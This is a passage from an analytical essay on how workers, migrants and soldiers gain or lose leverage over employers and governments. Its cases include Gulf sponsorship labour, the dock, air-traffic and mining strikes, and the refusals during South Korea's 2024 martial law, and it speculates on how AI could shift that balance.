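| Qatar | 3.1 million | about 91% (estimate) | 99.4% |
| UAE | 11.3 million | about 88% (2019 estimate) | not published |
| Saudi Arabia | 35.3 million | 44.4% | 79.7% |

By common estimates, migrants make up about 90% of the UAE's workforce. They include consultants and doctors as well as builders, cleaners and drivers. Most employed citizens work for the state. Across the GCC, migrants make up 83.5% of the workforce, according to official data in Naukrigulf's *Labour force in GCC countries reaches 31.8 million* (2025).

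Beblawi's figure of 2–3% is a poor guide to how much labour an oil state needs. Few people pump the oil, but the country would be uninhabitable without the many who run the desalination plants, collect the rubbish and build the housing. Without foreign workers, Qatar's private sector would have about 10,000 people. By Borretti's formula, workers this essential would have power if they coordinated.

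### How sponsorship weakens workers

The sponsorship system, or *kafala*, ties each migrant's right of residence to an employer. In its strict form, a worker needs the employer's permission to change jobs or leave the country. An employer can report a worker who leaves the job as having "absconded", which can lead to detention and deportation. Many workers have also borrowed to pay a recruiter, so if they are sent home early, they may have no wage to repay the debt.

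An ordinary employer can threaten only a worker's pay, but a sponsor can also threaten their home, legal status and chance of another job. In terms of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, sponsorship makes the alternatives to a job worse, so an employer can offer less and still keep the worker. Sponsorship needs far fewer guards than serfdom did because the state keeps the records and controls the border.

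Beblawi noticed that citizens also earn money from the system. Because the law reserves many trades for nationals, a sponsor can lend his name to a foreigner's business in return for a share of the proceeds. This gives sponsors a reason to defend the restrictions.

Employers can also recruit from abroad. The number of foreign workers in Kuwait's private sector fell 17% between 2019 and 2021, after the pandemic began, but by 2024 it was slightly above its 2019 level. Kuwait could not have replaced all 1.6 million of these workers in a week, so a general strike would still have been devastating. But Gulf governments can usually deport the organisers long before a strike spreads that far. Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE do not allow independent trade unions, and migrants living in the same dormitory may have no common language.

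### What strikes have achieved

Migrants strike anyway, mostly over unpaid wages or pay cuts. In July 2008 thousands of cleaners in Kuwait, most of them Bangladeshi, stopped work over very low pay. The strike won a minimum wage of 40 dinars a month for cleaners on state contracts, but the government deported hundreds of the strikers, who therefore did not benefit from it. In Abu Dhabi, the authorities deported several hundred construction workers after a strike in 2013.

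Deliveroo riders in Dubai stopped work in May 2022 over a plan to cut their pay per delivery and lengthen their shifts, and the company dropped the plan within days. Riders for a competitor, Talabat, struck later that month for a raise and did not get one. Blocking a cut may be easier than winning an increase, and Deliveroo also had a reputation to protect in Europe.

That August, at least 60 workers blocked a road in Doha, Qatar, because their employer had not paid them for months. Qatar detained and deported some of them, and its labour ministry said it would pay the overdue wages. These governments seem willing to settle workers' grievances, but they punish workers for raising them as a group.

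### Reforms in Qatar and Saudi Arabia

Qatar changed its labour rules under pressure from abroad, as it prepared to host the 2022 football World Cup and faced a complaint at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. By early 2020 it had ended exit permits for most workers. Later that year it let migrants change jobs without their employer's consent, and in March 2021 it introduced a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals (about $275) a month, plus food and housing or an allowance for them.

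Both measures had some effect. The ILO reported that the minimum wage raised basic pay for about 280,000 people, or 13% of the workforce, and that Qatar approved roughly 350,000 job changes in about two years. The approvals show that many workers could change jobs, but not whether they earned more afterwards. Employers can still cancel a residence permit or file a false absconding report, and human rights groups were still documenting widespread abuse in 2026.

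The best evidence on pay comes from the UAE, which in 2011 began letting migrants change employers when their contracts ended. The economists Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang used payroll records to compare workers whose contracts ended just before and just after the change. The reform raised the earnings of migrants already in the country by about 10%, and fewer of them went home. The freedom to leave an employer therefore gave these workers some bargaining power without a strike, as it had in England after the Black Death. But firms hired fewer new migrants and paid them less.

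Saudi Arabia's 2021 reform lets many private-sector workers change jobs after a year and travel without their employer's approval. It excluded domestic workers, farm workers and private drivers, who are among the most isolated. The reform's effect on pay is less clear. Argaam's *Saudi workforce rises to 18.2M in Q2 2025* reports that foreigners earned an average of 3,933 riyals a month that quarter and Saudis 11,034, but much of that gap reflects differences in occupation. The Gulf Research Center counted 9.4 million foreigners in the private sector in 2024, up from 6.2 million in 2021. With that many new arrivals, employers had little need to outbid each other for workers already there.

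None of these reforms gave migrants a vote or a secure right to stay. Migration Information Source notes that Gulf governments still classify non-citizens as temporary workers, however long they have lived there.

### When the supply of new workers fell

In late February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which struck back at the Gulf states. The war tested how much migrants' leverage depends on the supply of replacements. By June, early data showed a sharp fall in the number of workers leaving for the Gulf from the main sending countries, according to MEED's *Iran conflict curbs migrant labour flows to Gulf* (2026).

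Gulf Times' *'No other option'* (2026) reports that most workers already in the Gulf stayed and put up with worse terms, though they might have used the shortage of newcomers to demand more. Dubai's tourism and service firms cut jobs and salaries. A Syrian woman who had taken a pay cut said she could still earn far more in Dubai than in Syria, and her parents relied on the money she sent. The test is imperfect because the war reduced employers' demand for labour as well as the supply. Still, it shows that a shortage of replacements does little to help people who cannot afford to go home.

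Governments also made it harder for workers to communicate. Human Rights Watch's *Gulf States* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International, describes random police checks of migrants' phones and more than 1,000 arrests across the region over information about the conflict. A restaurant worker in Kuwait said that people caught with footage of attacks had been fined up to 1,000 dinars, nearly seven times his monthly pay. The checks targeted war footage, but workers also became afraid to complain about their employers. A government can frighten people into silence by inspecting a few phones, without using AI to read every message, though AI would make the checks more thorough.

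### Provided for or needed

Citizens and migrants in the Gulf oil states are both politically weak, for different reasons. Citizens receive money, services and jobs, although the economy could run without most of their work. Migrants keep the economy running but have no say in how the state treats them. Kulveit and colleagues' comparison is about the citizens, but the argument that people keep leverage until robots arrive is about workers like the migrants.

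Citizens' benefits and political rights depend on the ruler's willingness to provide them. Kuwait had the most assertive elected parliament in the Gulf until May 2024, when the emir suspended it for up to four years. Since then the government has also stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, and with it their claim to state benefits. Kuwaitis could put little pressure on the government by striking, because foreigners do nearly all of the country's work.

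This generosity is partly self-interested, however, because citizens can still riot and rulers recruit many of their soldiers and officials from among them. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in extra spending on jobs, housing and benefits. It is unclear how much these payments make people passive. Hertog (2020), in *The rentier mentality, 30 years on*, pointed out that researchers had hardly tested this claim in the three decades since Beblawi's generation proposed it.

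Cognitive automation could put many people elsewhere in the same position as Gulf citizens. Former office workers who took manual jobs would instead be needed as migrants are in the Gulf, but a government could not deport them for striking. Citizens would be most vulnerable if the state filled manual jobs with temporary foreign workers, because citizens would then have no essential work to withhold and the government could deport the foreign workers who did.

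## Strikes at docks, mines and airports

Governments cannot deport strikers who are citizens, and where unions are legal, a very small group can sometimes hold up a nation's trade. In November 2026, about 250 watchmen nearly did so at Los Angeles and Long Beach, the two busiest container ports in the United States. They check lorries and staff at the terminal gates and patrol the docks. MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026) puts them at about 2% of the ports' workers, but their employers estimated that a strike would disrupt terminals handling more than half of the cargo. The employers offered to raise average full-time earnings from more than $170,000 a year to $198,000. The two sides reached a tentative agreement on 21 November, before a strike began, according to gCaptain's *Southern California Port Employers, Watchmen Union Reach Tentative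 Deal* (2026).

The terminal gates are a chokepoint, a place or task through which so much traffic passes that a few workers can stop a large part of the economy. Serfs and Gulf migrants also did essential work, but they were spread across thousands of estates and building sites, where a stoppage by one group did little harm to anyone except its employer.

### Position and organisation

The sociologist Wright (2000) distinguishes two sources of workers' power in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*. Structural, or positional, power "results simply from the location of workers within the economic system". Associational, or organisational, power comes from unions, parties and other bodies that workers form.

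Beverly Silver, another sociologist, later divided positional power into two kinds. Workers have marketplace power when employers would struggle to find other people with their skills. They have workplace power when stopping their own work stops many other people's. A surgeon with a rare speciality has a lot of marketplace power, but a hospital can carry on without her for a week. The watchmen have little marketplace power, since many people could learn to guard a gate, but they have workplace power because lorries cannot enter while it is unguarded.

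The watchmen also have organisational power, because they belong to the same union as the West Coast's dockers. In October their local president wrote to other maritime unions asking for support. Schuler (2026), in *Strike Threat Looms at Eight Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Terminals*, notes that a strike's wider effect would depend on whether other workers refused to cross the picket lines. The employers might have replaced 250 guards fairly quickly, but they could not have replaced thousands of crane drivers who refused to cross.

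### Coal and oil

*Carbon democracy* (Mitchell, 2009) argues that this kind of positional power helped to create mass democracy. By the late nineteenth century, industrial countries got most of their energy from a few coalfields. The coal travelled along railways and canals that branched at each end but had a single main channel in between. Miners, railwaymen and dockers worked at the junctions, so they could cut off energy to distant factories and cities.

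Miners were also unusually hard to supervise. They often worked in pairs in separate underground chambers and decided for themselves where to cut and how much coal to leave to hold up the roof. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average worker in a major industry. A wave of coal strikes in Germany in 1889 pushed the new Kaiser into supporting labour reforms. Mitchell concludes that the threat to energy supplies helped persuade industrialists and their political allies to accept welfare programmes and universal suffrage.

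If he is right, coal miners won both better pay and a say in government, which English labourers failed to do after the Black Death. The link between strikes and the vote is hard to prove, because Britain had already extended the vote to many working men in 1867 and 1884, before its largest coal strikes, and the First World War gave governments other reasons to widen it. The case that strikes led to welfare and labour laws is stronger, because officials at the time said that strikes worried them.

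Oil needs fewer workers than coal for the same amount of energy because underground pressure brings it to the surface, and those workers are above ground, where managers can see them. Pumps and pipelines replace the railwaymen who moved coal. Tankers can change course at sea, so when a strike closes one oilfield, the buyer can get oil from another. Mitchell compares this network to an electrical grid, in which energy can flow around a blockage. He reports that American planners encouraged western Europe to switch to oil after the Second World War partly to weaken its coal miners.

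Employers and governments reduced the miners' leverage by making coal less necessary, without needing a machine that could dig it as well as a miner. Manual workers could therefore lose their leverage before robots can do their jobs, if planners redesign the economy to avoid needing those jobs.

In *Book Review*, the geographer Labban (2013) criticises the book that grew out of Mitchell's article for attributing to coal and pipelines what workers achieved by organising, and for choosing its examples of oil strikes selectively. Labban also sees a contradiction between Mitchell's claim that oil networks are very hard to disrupt and how often governments and oil companies have disrupted them.

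One of Mitchell's own examples supports this criticism. In 1948 Iraqi oil workers shut down K3, a pumping station where the pipeline from Kirkuk divided. They held this chokepoint for two weeks. The company then surrounded the station with machine guns and armoured cars and cut off its food. The strikers began marching to Baghdad, and police trapped them at Fallujah. Armed force defeated the strike, and the fluidity of oil had little to do with it.

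Iran's revolution is a larger counterexample. The oil industry employed about 2.3% of Iranian workers, or 4.5% including subcontractors' staff, according to Weekly Worker's *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*. Their strikes in 1978–79 still stopped exports and deprived the Shah's government of its main income. *Linkages of oil and politics* (Jafari, 2019) takes the scale of these strikes as evidence against Mitchell's generalisation about oil. Jafari thinks the revolution's outcome was open until late, and adds that the workers never built an independent organisation. Their positional power helped bring down the government, but they weren't organised enough to decide what replaced it.

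Mitchell's account of coal holds up better against these objections than his account of oil. He writes in the article that miners' power came "not just" from their organisations, which allows for both organisation and control of a chokepoint as sources of power. A chokepoint gives workers an opportunity, but they still need an organisation to use it and some protection from the police and the army.

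### The American dock strike of 2024

On 1 October 2024, members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas, in their first coast-wide strike since 1977. Most reports say 45,000 workers struck at 36 ports. FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports* counts only 24,000 container workers at 14 ports under the resulting contract, so those figures may overstate how many workers it took to stop container traffic.

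Rojas (2026) explains in *Dockworkers walked off 36 ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts* that a container port works as a queue. When the cranes stop, ships stay at the quay, later ships wait offshore, and the trailers holding containers already unloaded remain in use. Each hour of delay therefore costs more than the one before. JPMorgan analysts put the cost of the strike at up to $5 billion a day, while the Conference Board, a business research group, estimated about $540 million. The estimates differ so much partly because it is hard to decide how much to count as lost when cargo arrives late. Even the lower estimate comes to about $12,000 a day for each of the 45,000 strikers, far more than any of them earned.

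The union suspended the strike after three days, when the employers increased their offer from a raise of nearly 50% over six years to 62%. According to Fortune (2025), this would take the top hourly wage from $39 to $63. Importers had shipped some goods early and sent others through the West Coast, so shops had few shortages by then. The employers gave way to avoid the losses that a longer strike would have caused.

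Politics also helped the dockers. The Taft-Hartley Act lets a president ask a court to suspend a strike for 80 days if it endangers the country's health or safety. Five weeks before an election, President Biden said he would not use it, and his officials pressed the employers to improve their offer. The dispute over machines continued into the winter, and in December president-elect Trump publicly took the union's side. He wrote that automation saved too little money to justify the harm to American workers, as Transport Topics' *Port Strike Averted as Dockworkers Ratify New Contract* recounts. The union and the employers settled in January 2025, a week before their deadline.

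### What the contract did about machines

Nearly 99% of voting ILA members approved the contract (ILA, *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen's Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports*, 2025). It runs until 30 September 2030 and forbids fully automated terminals and equipment. Supply Chain Dive (2025) reports that "fully automated" means devoid of human interaction, so a crane that does most of its work alone is allowed if a person takes some part.

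Employers must add one job for each semi-automated crane, including cranes they already have. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* observes that this still leaves less work for people than ordinary cranes would. The Port of Virginia planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its existing 116, so the rule would require 152 jobs there. Employers must also train ILA members to work with the new equipment, according to the *Memorandum of Settlement* (2025) signed by USMX, the employers' alliance.

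In New Jersey the new workers will maintain the cranes instead of operating them. This may protect jobs better than it protects the union's leverage, because a crane stops at once when its operators strike but keeps running without mechanics until something breaks. A union can therefore save every job and still lose much of its ability to stop the port.

The contract has postponed the conflict over automation but not ended it. In November 2025 the ILA met dockers' unions from other countries in Lisbon to plan joint resistance. The Maritime Executive's *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront* describes a similar dispute in Australia. Dockers have also acted together across borders for other purposes. The Chief's *Dockworkers worldwide strike against arms shipments* (2026) reports that unions in Europe and beyond stopped work on 30 October 2026 over arms shipments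 and working conditions. *Historic dockworkers strike idles 113 ports in global anti-war action* (Harrison, 2026), a sympathetic account in a left-wing newspaper, puts the total at about 113 ports in 22 countries.

International action of this kind addresses the weakness that Mitchell saw in oil strikes. A shipping company can divert a ship from one closed port, but has fewer choices if the neighbouring ports are closed too. A one-day strike does not show that dockers could keep so many ports closed for a month, when strikers would need money and would face different laws in each country.

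### Robots at Hyundai

The best-known labour dispute over robots in 2026 took place at the South Korean carmaker Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics. Hyundai plans to use Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas robots at its factory in the US state of Georgia from 2028, and later at other plants. In June, Hyundai's Korean workers voted by 92% to authorise a strike, and their union demanded a veto over the robots (Stan, 2026, *Hyundai robot strike*).

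Between July and 21 August the union held 15 strikes totalling 60 hours, including its first full-day strike in ten years. Industry sources estimated that Hyundai had lost production of about 55,200 vehicles, worth more than 2.3 trillion won ($1.7 billion), according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). The same newspaper also reported a lower estimate of just over 1 trillion won.

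The workers won higher pay, bonuses and a promise of 500 new technical jobs at Korean plants by 2028. Hyundai also agreed to share information about new technology and to respond jointly with the union to changes in the industry, but the workers did not win a veto, so the decision stays with the company. Members approved the deal with 61.55% of votes cast, a much narrower margin than the American dockers' (최, 2026, *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원*).

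It is unclear how hard the union fought over robots. The Korean journalist Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, calls new technology one of the key issues that delayed agreement. 최 lists pay, bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers as the main disagreements, but not robots. A union with several demands may give up protection it will need in five years in exchange for money now.

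Strikers could also do less because the robots' first location is a factory in Georgia, and Korean workers can stop production lines only in Korea. Hyundai can test and improve the robots in Georgia, and by the time they arrive in Korea, the company may depend less on the workers who oppose them.

### How the British government outlasted the 1926 strike

Britain's General Strike had far more participants than any of these disputes and failed in nine days. The dispute behind it began in July 1925, when mine owners announced wage cuts and the railway and transport unions threatened to stop moving coal. The government gave way on what the unions called Red Friday and agreed to subsidise miners' wages for nine months. Stanley Baldwin, the prime minister, later explained that the government was "not ready".

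The government used those nine months to prepare. It divided the country into regions under civil commissioners, who could act for ministers if communications failed. Local committees listed lorries and arranged supplies of food and fuel. Power stations and railways built up stocks of coal. A private body called the Organisation for the Maintenance of Supplies registered volunteers and later gave their names to the government.

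The subsidy ended on 30 April 1926. The owners locked out about a million miners who would not accept lower pay. On the night of 3 May, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation of unions, called out more than 1.5 million other workers, including railwaymen, dockers, printers and steelworkers. The strike failed even though most of them obeyed the call.

Students, retired officers and office workers drove buses, lorries and a few trains. On the railways, they moved only a small fraction of the usual freight and had several accidents, some of them fatal. But the government needed only enough food, power and transport to avoid a crisis, and lorries could carry most of the food.

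When pickets blocked the London docks, soldiers and armoured cars escorted a convoy of lorries carrying flour past them to a depot in Hyde Park. Sailors worked in power stations, and generators on submarines kept meat frozen in the docks' warehouses. The government also recruited more than 200,000 special constables.

Meanwhile the unions were spending heavily on strike pay. Baldwin presented the strike as an attack on the constitution, which embarrassed TUC leaders who had wanted a wage settlement, not a revolution. On 11 May a High Court judge called the strike illegal, which suggested that unions might have to pay damages. The TUC called it off the next day on the basis of a proposed settlement that the government had never accepted.

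The miners stayed out until the autumn, while Britain imported coal. Most were back by the end of November, working longer hours for lower pay. In 1927 Parliament banned sympathetic strikes that aimed to put pressure on the government.

The miners and railwaymen lost the strike of May 1926, although they held the same positions in the energy system as in July 1925, when the threat of a strike had been enough to win. The main difference was that the government had spent nine months preparing.

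### How the US government replaced air traffic controllers in 1981

American air traffic controllers were harder to replace than bus drivers. Early in 1981 their union, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO), demanded a $10,000 raise, a 32-hour week and earlier retirement. Its members overwhelmingly rejected the government's offer, and on 3 August about 13,000 of the roughly 17,000 controllers walked out.

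US law forbade federal employees to strike. President Reagan, whom PATCO had endorsed in the 1980 election, gave the strikers 48 hours to return. Only about 1,300 did. He dismissed the other 11,345 and barred them from working for the federal government again.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which employed the controllers, had been planning for a strike since 1980. A country cannot stockpile flights as it can coal, so the FAA reduced the number it had to handle. It ordered airlines to cut peak traffic at the busiest airports by about half, spaced aircraft further apart and held planes on the ground until there was room. About 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and several hundred military controllers directed the remaining traffic. Within days, airlines were operating about three-quarters of their normal flights.

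PATCO expected its members' skills to make them irreplaceable, and the strikers assumed that the government would need all of the usual flights. New controllers did take years to train, and staffing remained a problem through much of the decade. But the smaller workforce could run a reduced service while the FAA hired replacements.

Other workers could have strengthened the controllers' strike by refusing to work, but pilots and airline mechanics stayed on the job. Pilots' cooperation mattered most because they could have refused to fly on safety grounds. Canadian controllers stopped handling US flights for about two days. Most Americans polled supported the dismissals, perhaps because the controllers were already well paid and had broken a promise not to strike. Courts froze the union's strike fund of about $3.5 million and imposed heavy fines. In October the government withdrew PATCO's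 right to represent controllers.

This victory cost airlines a great deal of money, and training a new workforce probably cost more than a compromise would have. Reagan accepted these costs because he wanted to enforce the ban on strikes. The threat of damage from a strike gives workers leverage only if the other side cares more about avoiding the damage than about winning.

### Why some strikes succeed

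| | Britain, 1926 | US controllers, 1981 | US docks, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | Coal and food | None, so the FAA cut traffic | Goods that importers had shipped early |
| Substitutes | Volunteers, lorries and servicemen | Supervisors, non-strikers and military staff | West Coast ports for some cargo |
| Law | A judge called the strike illegal | Illegal | Legal, and the president refused to intervene |
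| Political support | Government hostile, public divided | Government and most of the public hostile | Both main parties' leaders sympathetic |
| Strike funds | Draining quickly | Frozen by courts | Hardly tested in three days |

Stockpiles alone do not explain these results, since American importers had them too. Stockpiles delay shortages, but the delay helps only a side that can use it. In 1926 and 1981 the government could provide a reduced service indefinitely, so it would outlast the strikers' savings. In 2024 the employers had no comparable way to run 36 ports, and the government would not help them find one.

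Law and political support affected whether the other side could bring in substitutes. An American president determined to break the dock strike could have sought an injunction and perhaps used military staff to move urgent cargo. The dockers won partly because elected politicians, who needed votes, preferred not to do this. Their victory is therefore weaker evidence for positional power than it looks.

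Three disputes are too few to separate these causes fully, and each also depended on particular people and chance events. The comparison between 1925 and 1926 is more informative because so much else stayed the same. It suggests that surprise is one of the most valuable advantages strikers can have.

### How AI could change planning and supplies

Most of the work that defeated these strikes was administrative. Officials in 1925 had to find out who owned lorries, decide which loads mattered most and arrange for drivers to collect them. The FAA had to redraw the national flight schedule. AI could do this kind of planning much faster and keep an up-to-date plan for every union and port. A government that could prepare so quickly would seldom need to postpone a strike with a nine-month subsidy, as Baldwin did.

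AI could also improve rerouting during a strike by comparing thousands of combinations of ships, ports and trains, and it could work out which parts each factory should conserve. More of the economy would then work like Mitchell's oil network, where traffic can move around a blockage.

Rerouting cargo during a strike still requires spare port capacity, lorries, cranes and track, which software cannot supply. Los Angeles and Long Beach handled a record 2.04 million standard container units in September 2026, so they probably had little room for cargo from other ports. In normal times, companies also use better planning to save money by keeping smaller stocks and fewer idle machines, which leaves them more exposed when a chokepoint closes. AI would therefore help a government willing to pay for reserves more than a company trying to keep its costs low.

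AI companies also depend on ports. MarineLink notes that September's record cargo included equipment for building AI data centres. Until machines can do all the work of making and moving such equipment, dockers can delay the growth of AI by striking, although a strike would not stop data centres that are already running.

### How AI could change the supply of replacements

Office workers who lost their jobs to AI would first weaken strikers' marketplace power, because an employer looking for a new guard or driver would have many applicants to choose from. Strikers would still have workplace power, since a gate with no guard would stay closed, but only until their replacements arrived.

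The volunteers of 1926 were often students and professional people who helped for a few days out of conviction or for the adventure. Displaced office workers would have a stronger reason to stay, because they would need the wages. They might also sympathise with the strikers, particularly if they had lost their own jobs to AI, but refusing the work would make it harder to pay for food and rent.

Skill would protect strikers less if AI could teach their replacements quickly. A replacement with a headset and a camera could take instructions from AI while working, as in the society of AI-directed labour that Cotra and Lee imagined. That might be enough for checking lorries or sorting parcels, but it would be riskier for lifting a container over other workers, because a slow or misunderstood instruction could kill someone.

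At some chokepoints, AI could break a strike without robots or replacement workers, because the strikers' work is cognitive. Air traffic controllers watch screens and talk to pilots, so a reliable enough AI system could take over during a strike like PATCO's. The same is true of workers who guide semi-automated cranes from a control room, since the crane already does the lifting. The dockers' ban on full automation protects that role until 2030, but only as long as employers and courts respect the contract.

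Air traffic controllers and crane operators are probably among the workers with the most leverage over a modern economy. If cognitive automation replaced them, manual workers could lose some of their most powerful allies, even if nobody automated the manual work. A port would still need people to lash containers and repair cranes, but it might keep operating for longer if they went on strike.

### Money, law and public support

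AI would affect what strikers have to live on mainly through their families' finances. A docker whose partner has an office salary can strike for longer than one who supports several unemployed relatives. If governments replaced lost wages with an unconditional income, every worker would in effect have a permanent strike fund. A government could weaken that protection by stopping payments to people who strike illegally, so the rules attached to the income would matter as much as its size.

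Unions could also use AI to help find the parts of a supply chain where a short strike would do the most damage, translate between members who speak different languages, and check employers' claims about what they can afford. These tools would be most useful to small unions that cannot pay for lawyers and economists. They would not help much against an employer that has better data about its own supply chain and can read messages on company systems.

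People who had lost office jobs might resent a watchman earning $198,000, or they might see dockers as the last group able to bargain on everyone's behalf. Their reaction would probably depend partly on the strikers' aims. They would have little reason to support a strike only for dockers' pay, but they would have a stake in a strike for public incomes or limits on AI. However, the law in many countries restricts strikes over general political aims much more tightly than strikes over pay, as it did in Britain before 2024.

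The American dockers benefited because politicians were competing for workers' votes. If AI systems made more of the government's decisions, the government could treat strikers as harshly as it treated the air traffic controllers in 1981, even if their strike was as damaging as the one in 2024.

At K3 and in London, the authorities also needed armed people to carry out that response. AI could have planned the convoy from the London docks and chosen a quieter route, but soldiers would still have had to escort the flour and be willing to act against the pickets.

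## Soldiers and police ordered to act against civilians

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean soldiers and police had a few hours to decide whether to act against their own parliament. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at 10:28 pm, although there was no war or uprising. The constitution required him to lift it if a majority of the National Assembly's 300 members demanded this, so he needed armed people to keep at least 150 lawmakers out of the chamber or remove them before they could vote.

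### The night at the National Assembly

About 1,900 police blocked the entrances, according to the Blog of the International Journal of Constitutional Law, and some lawmakers climbed over the walls. The army chief, Park An-su, became martial law commander and issued a decree banning political activity. Police then closed the compound to everyone, including lawmakers. Around midnight more than 200 soldiers arrived, some by helicopter.

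*The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, the Constitutional Court's 2025 verdict removing Yoon from office, sets out the orders. Yoon called the national police chief six times. He told Kwak Jong-keun, head of the Army Special Warfare Command, that too few lawmakers seemed to have arrived for a vote, and told him to have his troops break down the doors and "drag out all the people in there". The defence minister told the counterintelligence command to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the speaker and the party leaders. Other soldiers searched the National Election Commission without a warrant and took its staff's phones.

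Some of the troops at the Assembly broke windows and climbed into the main building. Parliamentary staff had piled furniture against the doors, and they sprayed the troops with fire extinguishers. At about 1 am the 190 lawmakers who had got in, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to end martial law. The troops soon withdrew, and the cabinet lifted martial law at about 4:30 am. The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the "passive performance of duties by the military and police".

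### Who obeyed and who stalled

Hardly anyone refused openly. The special forces flew to the Assembly. Prosecutors said Colonel Kim Hyun-tae, who led their 707 unit, blockaded the building, broke in through the windows, and tried to enter the chamber and cut the power (최, 2026, *법원, '국회 봉쇄' 혐의 전 707단장 '징역 12년' 선고*). Lee Jin-woo, head of the Capital Defense Command, had written a plan for a blockade the day before. After Yoon told him to have lawmakers carried out one by one, Lee passed the order down.

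Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, one of Lee's subordinates, received the order but did not pass it on. He testified at the Constitutional Court that he did not think his soldiers could or should carry it out, and that he told reinforcements to stop before a bridge on the way to the Assembly.

Several of the most useful delays came from people doing desk work. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, an operations officer who controlled the airspace over central Seoul, withheld clearance for the special forces' helicopters because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight. This delayed the troops by about 40 minutes while lawmakers kept arriving. Counterintelligence officers with orders to seize the election commission's servers consulted military lawyers, who objected, and some teams waited at a distance. Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service, testified that he did not help find the people on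 the arrest list.

Some of this testimony is self-serving, since every officer had a reason to say they had been reluctant. But the outcome supports it, because trained special forces in the building could probably have cleared a room of unarmed politicians if they had been determined to.

### What the courts have decided

In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection (Connor, *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*, 2026). The former defence minister received 30 years and the former national police chief 12 (Korean Law Demystified, 2026). In September the court gave five military commanders between nine and 18 years (The Korea Times, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*, 2026).

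Lower-ranking officers also received prison sentences. Colonel Kim of the 707 unit received 12 years in August, and Lee Sang-hyun, a special forces brigade commander, received ten (윤, 2026, *법원, ‘계엄 가담’ 김현태 징역 12년 선고*). The court acquitted some of the other officers in that trial (Seoul Shinmun, 2026, *‘내란 가담’ 군 전직 간부에 중형*). In October, another court acquitted two former generals accused of helping to plan martial law at a fast-food restaurant (The Korea Herald, 2026, *Court acquits ex-generals accused of planning martial law at burger joint*).

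최 (2026), in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형*, reports that the judges in the commanders' trial gave Lee Jin-woo credit for sending his troops unarmed, and Park credit for forbidding the special forces to use tasers or blank rounds. But they did not accept the lack of violence as a defence for Lee, because they attributed it to citizens and to passive field commanders and soldiers. Kwak, who had carried out more of the plan at the Assembly than anyone else, received the shortest sentence of the five after testifying consistently about what Yoon had told him to do.

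Yoon maintains that he sent the troops only to keep order (WBHM's *South Korea’s president removed from office over ill-fated declaration of martial law*). An appeals court will rule on his life sentence on 26 January 2027, and prosecutors have asked it for the death penalty (EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, 2026). On 4 December 2026, appeal judges also gave him 23 years for sending drones into North Korea to create a pretext for martial law (The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026).

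The only martial law case to reach a final verdict by July 2026 partly concerned another armed group, Yoon's presidential guards. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that he received seven years for offences that included using the guards to resist arrest. On 3 January 2025 about 200 guards and soldiers formed a human wall at his residence, and investigators gave up after more than five hours. Before returning, the investigators warned the guards that obstruction was a crime and promised that nobody would suffer for ignoring an order to obstruct them. On 15 January they came with far more police, and most of the guards stayed out of the way. The guards had the same employer and much the same orders on both days, but by 15 January they had good reason to think that Yoon would lose.

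### Beijing, 1989

Chinese leaders had much longer to overcome reluctance in their army. On 18 May 1989, with students occupying Tiananmen Square, Major General Xu Qinxian received an oral order to bring the 38th Group Army into Beijing, but he refused to lead the troops. In footage of his secret court martial, which surfaced in November 2025, he explained that a commander who handled such a task badly could go down in history as a criminal. The court sentenced him to five years in prison.

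After he refused, the leadership replaced him, and on the night of 3 June his former army, the 38th, shot its way through crowds on the western approach to the square. Hundreds, possibly thousands, of people died in the city.

Troops had first tried to enter Beijing two weeks earlier, on 20 May, but residents surrounded the convoys, fed the soldiers and argued with them, and commanders pulled the troops back to the outskirts. There they spent days on political instruction while more units arrived from distant provinces. By June the leadership had about 200,000 troops, so it could act even though many of them were unwilling. The 28th Group Army halted among angry crowds on 4 June, and its soldiers abandoned dozens of vehicles. General Yang Baibing later reported that about 110 officers had seriously breached discipline and 1,400 soldiers had dropped their weapons and run away.

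### Moscow, 1991

In August 1991 the heads of the Soviet army, police and security service (the KGB) tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They sent tanks into Moscow but did not immediately arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. From the republic's parliament building, the White House, Yeltsin called for resistance, and tens of thousands of people gathered around the building.

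The plotters planned an attack for the early hours of 21 August. Paratroopers and interior ministry troops would clear a path through the crowd, and the KGB's Alpha unit would then break in. Alpha's officers inspected the site, expected heavy civilian casualties and told their commander that they would not go. Pavel Grachev, who led the paratroopers, was in contact with both sides, and the interior ministry's troops stayed where they were. Each force could cite the others' absence as a reason not to move. Three young men died in a confrontation with armoured vehicles that night, and the defence minister ordered the troops out of the city the next morning.

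The participants disagree about whether anyone gave a final order to attack, and after Yeltsin won, they had an incentive to say they had refused. Still, the units that the plan depended on did not attack.

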